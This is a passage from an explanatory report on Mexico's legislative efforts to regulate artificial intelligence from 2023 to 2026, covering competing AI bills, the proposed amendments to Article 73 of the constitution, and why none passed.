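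Jiménez kept a risk classification but dropped the IFT, which by then was due to close. Her bill provides for a National AI Council and a platform for auditing algorithms. An audit can examine real decisions made by a system already in use, so it can catch problems that a permit procedure would miss. An auditor could compare the applicants the hiring tool had recommended with those it had rejected, but by then some applicants would already have missed out on the job.

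Óscar Bautista Villegas of the PVEM followed with a General Law for the Ethical and Technological Development of Artificial Intelligence, which appeared in the Gaceta Parlamentaria on 17 September. On 3 December Senator Juanita Guerra Mena, also from the PVEM group, proposed the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a law on the use and control of AI in government and business.

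Both PVEM legislators proposed general laws, whereas Monreal and Jiménez had proposed federal ones. A general law can also bind states and municipalities, which run many of the services where AI could do harm. For example, a state prosecutor's office might use facial recognition, or a municipal government might use software to decide which households to inspect.

None of the three bills became law in 2025. Guerra's bill had less than two weeks before the autumn session ended. The two deputies' bills had more time, and under the chamber's rules committees can still report on them until the LXVI Legislature ends in August 2027.

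Later proposals returned to parts of Monreal's scheme. Morrison Foerster lists a bill of 11 February 2026 that would regulate AI systems under the telecommunications law, with prohibited practices and requirements for high-risk systems. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses* describes another proposal, a broad federal law that would create new regulatory institutions and impose fines and prison terms. It targets sexual deepfakes, electoral manipulation and weapons that kill without human input, among other things. Monreal's penalties would have applied mainly to companies that supplied AI, whereas prison terms for deepfakes would also apply to individuals who misuse it.

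Choosing a general law made the constitutional question harder to avoid. A sponsor of a federal law can argue, as Loyola Vera did, that Article 73 already covers AI as an information technology. But unlike the clauses on the environment and private security, the information technology clause does not require Congress to divide duties among the three levels of government. Bautista and Guerra therefore needed either a broad reading of Article 73 or an amendment to it.

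## The initiatives to let Congress legislate on AI

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators from seven parties signed proposals to add AI to the constitution. Most would have amended Article 73 to give Congress an explicit power to legislate on AI. Government and opposition members proposed nearly the same change, in some cases putting the same two words in the same clause. Neither chamber had passed any of the proposals by the end of 2025.

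### Whether Congress already had the power

Loyola Vera had treated AI as one of the information and communication technologies in clause XVII of Article 73. This reading is persuasive for commercial AI. The clause names a broad category, so it can cover technologies that did not exist when Congress wrote it, and a chatbot that processes information and answers questions over the internet fits easily. If AI needed its own entry in the constitution, the next major kind of software might too.

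Congress can also regulate AI through its powers over commerce, labour and copyright, as it did in its 2026 reform on AI clones of performers. Monreal defended that reform as a way to make sure performers consent and are paid, according to El Cronista's *Reforma a la LFT cambia para siempre el uso de la IA*.

The opposing argument is based on Article 124, which leaves all other powers to the states. Some AI has little to do with communication. A factory robot that sorts parts by camera may never send data outside the building, and a program that reads X-rays is mainly a medical tool. If a court held that clause XVII did not cover such systems, a company fined under a federal AI law could have the fine overturned.

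Imelda Sanmiguel, a PAN senator, made this argument cautiously in *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto* (Sanmiguel Sánchez, 2025). She says that legislators had debated federal competence over AI in the previous Congress and that it would be better to remove any doubt before building a regulatory strategy, but she does not claim that Congress lacked the power. Her proposal is hard to fault on those terms, since an amendment takes little effort when both sides support it and a law that the courts strike down is a serious setback. But legislators drafted statutes despite the doubt, and no committee is known to have turned down an AI bill because of it.

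The doubt is more serious for a general law, which also needs a constitutional basis for dividing duties among the three levels of government. If a city uses AI cameras to issue traffic fines, for example, Congress could plausibly regulate the company that sells the software under clause XVII. But if Congress required a municipal official to check every fine, the city could ask the Supreme Court to strike down the requirement, because traffic is a municipal responsibility. In *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, Flores Alcántara (2026) favours a general law based on cooperation between the levels of government, and wants Congress to take particular care over its constitutional basis because AI can affect fundamental rights.

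### The wording of the initiatives

| Date | Lead sponsors | Party | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Ramírez Aguilar, Gálvez, Paredes, Álvarez Icaza | Morena, PAN, PRI, Grupo Plural | Power over AI, cybersecurity and "neurorights" |
| May 2024 | Velázquez Flores | PRD | Power to pass AI laws covering all levels of government |
| 11 February 2025 | Sanmiguel Sánchez | PAN | AI added to clause XVII |
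| 19 February 2025 | Monreal | Morena | Power over AI in Article 73 |
| 29 April 2025 | Moya Bastón, Döring Casar | PAN | AI added to clause XVII, with 180 days to adapt other laws |
| July 2025 | Reyes de la Torre | MC | A new clause on AI in Article 73 |
| 6 August 2025 | Ávila Villegas | PVEM, with deputies from four other parties | Principles for AI and emerging technologies |
| 26 November 2025 | Ortega Pacheco | MC | AI added to clause XVII, with 180 days to pass a general law |
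| August 2026 | Jiménez Godoy | Morena | "Use and implementation" of AI systems added to clause XVII |

The 2023 proposal came from senators of the governing party and the opposition, including Xóchitl Gálvez, who became the opposition's presidential candidate in 2024. It covered AI, cybersecurity and neurorights, which are proposed protections for mental privacy and brain data against technology that can read or alter brain activity. The senators' concerns included hacking and AI's effect on jobs at all wage levels, particularly well-paid ones, according to MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023).

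Jesús Alberto Velázquez Flores, a PRD deputy, came closest to providing a basis for a general law. His text would have let Congress pass AI laws that set "the bases" for the federation, the states, the municipalities and the boroughs of Mexico City, each within its own powers. But as Cámara de Diputados' *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes* (2024) quotes it, the sentence lacks a verb to specify whether these governments would coordinate, regulate or only apply federal rules.

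Most later sponsors proposed a simpler change, adding "artificial intelligence" to the list in clause XVII. Sanmiguel placed the words after the postal service, the PAN deputies Martha Amalia Moya Bastón and Federico Döring Casar after the internet, and Ivonne Ortega Pacheco of MC after information and communication technologies. The position probably makes no legal difference. All three versions would have settled whether Congress could pass a federal AI law but left the division of duties unclear.

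Sanmiguel Sánchez wanted certainty about which powers belonged to the federation and which to the states, but her amendment would only have added AI to a list of federal subjects. A state with its own AI law might then have had to defend its right to pass it. Velázquez's version had gaps, but it would have confirmed that states and municipalities had a role.

Ortega's text has a related problem. It would have given Congress 180 days to pass a general law, according to the Cámara de Diputados, but the amended clause would not have mentioned states or municipalities. Her supporters could have argued that an order to pass a general law implies the power to divide duties, but writing that power into the clause would have been safer. The chamber's staff also made an error in their comparison of the old and new texts by including AI in the column for the constitution in force.

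The PAN deputies gave Congress the same number of days but a less specific task. According to the Cámara de Diputados, Congress would have had to review existing legislation, amend it and pass new laws only where necessary. The result could have been a complete AI statute or a few changes to copyright and criminal law.

Iraís Virginia Reyes de la Torre of MC proposed adding a new clause to Article 73, in an initiative that the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) listed on 28 July. A separate clause leaves more room to set out a division of duties than an extra item in a long list does.

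Eruviel Ávila Villegas, the PVEM deputy who chaired the science committee, put together the broadest proposal of 2025. Ten PVEM deputies, four from Morena and one each from PT, MC and PRI signed it, so PAN was the only large party without a signatory. They wanted the constitution to require an approach to AI based on ethics, human rights and non-discrimination, and to direct the use of AI towards public benefit in areas such as education, health and public security.

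In their statement of reasons, published in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), Ávila and his co-signatories call for algorithms that people can explain and audit, clear liability when a system violates rights, and policies to help workers change jobs. They also warn against overregulation. Constitutional principles of this kind would last longer than an ordinary statute and could guide judges before Congress passed one. But they would leave practical questions open, such as who audits an algorithm and what happens if it fails.

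The same document describes the European Commission's fear that companies working across borders would face higher costs and more complexity if each member state adapted its own liability rules to AI. Mexican companies could face the same difficulty if the 31 states and Mexico City each wrote an AI law.

Both PAN and Morena moved toward amending the constitution. A PAN deputy had argued in 2023 that Congress could already legislate on AI, but PAN legislators proposed amendments in 2025. Monreal proposed a federal law in 2024 and a constitutional amendment a year later. Gabriela Jiménez Godoy of Morena proposed a federal law in April 2025, signed Ávila's initiative that August and introduced her own amendment to clause XVII in August 2026. By then, the Morena and PAN proposals differed by only a few words.

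### Why none advanced by the end of 2025

The two-thirds threshold did not block these initiatives. In September 2024 the amendment on the judiciary passed by 357 votes to 130 in the Chamber of Deputies and 86 to 41 in the Senate, according to Sizzltek's *LXVI Legislature of the Mexican Congress*. Two thirds of those voting was 325 deputies and 85 senators, so the Senate margin was one vote. On AI, however, the government would not have needed to rely on its own side alone, because PAN and MC were proposing amendments themselves.

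Both federal chambers approved an amendment to Article 73 on digital government while the AI initiatives were still pending. *Proyecto de dictamen de la Comisión de Puntos Constitucionales* (Congreso de Tabasco, 2025) shows that by March 2025 Tabasco's legislature was considering the amendment, which changes clause XXIX-Y, on simplifying administration and moving it online. Constitutional amendments reach the states only after both chambers have approved them.

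The Chamber of Deputies sent the proposals by Velázquez, by Moya and Döring, and by Ortega to its Constitutional Points Committee, and none is known to have received a committee report in 2025. One reason for the delay is that this committee handles amendments on every subject, so AI proposals compete with those on courts, elections and the police. Another is that Ávila's science committee, whose members had more reason to press for a decision, was not in charge of these three proposals.

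Some sponsors also filed late. Velázquez introduced his proposal about three and a half months before the LXV Legislature ended, and it lapsed with that Congress. Reyes and Ávila filed theirs during the summer recess, and Ortega's came less than three weeks before the autumn session closed. Timing cannot excuse the inaction on the Sanmiguel, Monreal and Moya initiatives, which were all pending before the summer, because Congress had the whole autumn session to consider them.

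A Senate commission set up to study AI, chaired by Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI, had decided to consult before drafting legislation. At the start of its second year, Zapata said the commission had opened a national debate, heard specialists from various sectors and analysed initiatives on neurorights, algorithmic transparency, identity theft and high-risk systems, Vocero reports. The new work plan was to examine the constitutional changes needed for a general law to regulate and promote AI. Senators from Morena, PVEM, PT and MC spoke in favour of it.

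Hearings made sense for a subject that few legislators knew well, and they account for some of the delay in the Senate. They explain less of the delay in the second half of 2025, because the commission had already published a working document in July specifying which articles of the constitution needed to change. The Senate's hearings also did not prevent the Chamber of Deputies from voting on Monreal's amendment.

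No leader of the majority is known to have said publicly why the amendments did not come to a vote, so the rest is inference. The most likely reason is that AI ranked below the government's other plans. A review of the autumn 2025 session by Diputados Morena (2025), the party's group in the lower chamber, highlights the 2026 budget, import and export taxes, federal fees and a ban on electronic cigarettes. Monreal, who led that group, had considerable influence over what reached the floor, yet the chamber did not vote on his own AI amendment. Zapata belonged to an opposition party and had much less influence over the timetable.

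### The commission's draft general law

The commission's July 2025 document proposes a General Law to Regulate and Promote AI in Mexico. Congress would first have to amend Article 3, on education, and Article 73, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026). The amended Article 73 would expressly give Congress power over AI and divide responsibilities between the federation and the states. The commission estimated that 17 other laws would then need adjusting.

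Like Monreal's 2024 bill, the draft sorts AI by risk, but it follows the EU AI Act more closely. It bans specific uses, including cognitive manipulation and social scoring, whereas Monreal's bill used a broad test of harm. Its high, limited and minimal risk tiers also correspond to those in the EU Act.

The commission announced on 21 April 2026 that it was ready to present an initiative. Nine days later it said it was preparing a legal framework and a national plan. The spring session ended that week without a complete bill reaching the floor.

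Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz of Morena had supported the commission's work plan, but on 11 February she introduced her own bill without waiting for it. Her National Law to Regulate the Use of AI would cover government and business and create a National AI Agency to classify systems, set criteria for assessing their impact and coordinate a national system. Fines would depend on the effects of the violation and on how much the offender gained. The bill is more centralized than the commission's plan, which starts with a constitutional amendment and shares powers with the states. The Senate sent the bill to committee.

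From February to April 2026 Congress again concentrated on other matters, mainly working hours, infrastructure, housing and electoral rules, according to the consultancy Integralia (2026). The government lost one constitutional vote, on an electoral reform that threatened the survival of its allies PVEM and PT. AI posed no such difficulty for the coalition, since deputies from both parties had signed Ávila's initiative.

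### The president's call and the promise of a law

The majority showed more interest after President Sheinbaum took up the subject in July. Uribe (2026) reports in *Inician foros sobre regulación de redes e IA* that her government began discussing social media and AI at its Monday press conferences, with a focus on protecting minors. Monreal named AI among five priority reforms for the session starting in September, according to El Imparcial's *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre* (2026). Morena's deputies said they were ready to legislate, and one of them, Claudia Rivera Vivanco, asked her colleagues to start the committee report on an initiative she had introduced a few weeks earlier, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. This sequence supports the view that the coalition had been waiting for a signal from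 the president.

Jiménez, by then deputy leader of Morena's group, introduced her amendment in the Permanent Commission, the body of legislators that sits during recesses. La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reports that it would change clause XVII. The new power would cover "the use and implementation" of AI systems, as quoted in Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). That phrase is narrower than "artificial intelligence" alone. It clearly covers a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications, but a developer could argue that it does not cover safety tests on a model not yet in service.

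In mid-September, a party group in the Chamber of Deputies promised to back Sheinbaum's call for AI rules once the constitutional amendment had passed, according to La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). A week later, ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026) described Congress as moving towards a general law by the end of the year. Specialists warned in the same report that Mexico still had no national vision for its role in AI. On 24 September, Sheinbaum called for a debate on AI and opposed banning it, according to Uribe's *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (2026).

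The Senate was still collecting opinions in November. The Mexican Academy of Communication had made 58 proposals on an AI bill the Senate was discussing, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026).

Some senators were also reconsidering the European model. At an event held by the Chinese company Huawei, Yeidckol Polevnsky of the PT, who chairs the Senate's Asia-Pacific committee, said that European law was very protective of people but limited innovation. She called China's rules the most advanced in the world and a possible inspiration for Mexico, according to El Economista's *Regulación de IA está en la agenda del Senado* (2026). Her preference for flexible legislation could affect a draft whose risk tiers come from Europe.

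Polevnsky had earlier urged the Senate to write a general law before each state wrote its own, Vocero reports. By mid-2026, at least one state, San Luis Potosí, had a law punishing the misuse of AI. In June of that year, Gabriela López Torres, a Morena member of the state's congress, proposed amending some of the law's provisions and repealing others. She argued that the state should protect people through rules compatible with the constitution, according to GlobalMedia's *Iniciativa para reformar ley de IA avanza*. Only one deputy supported her initiative.

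On 3 December 2026 Sheinbaum called AI regulation "indispensable" and announced forums with specialists and legislators for 2027 (Gutierrez, 2026, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*). She said Mexico could not fall behind other countries but needed a discussion to avoid making a mistake (Castillo Vázquez, 2026, *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*). The topics would include education, business, public services and data centres. Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) described the announcement as a postponement, which is fair because a law had been expected in 2026.

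Congress had passed no general AI law by that date and is not known to have passed an amendment adding AI to Article 73. The autumn session had less than two weeks left, and the next one comes shortly before the 2027 congressional elections. Integralia expects legislative work to slow as the elections approach.
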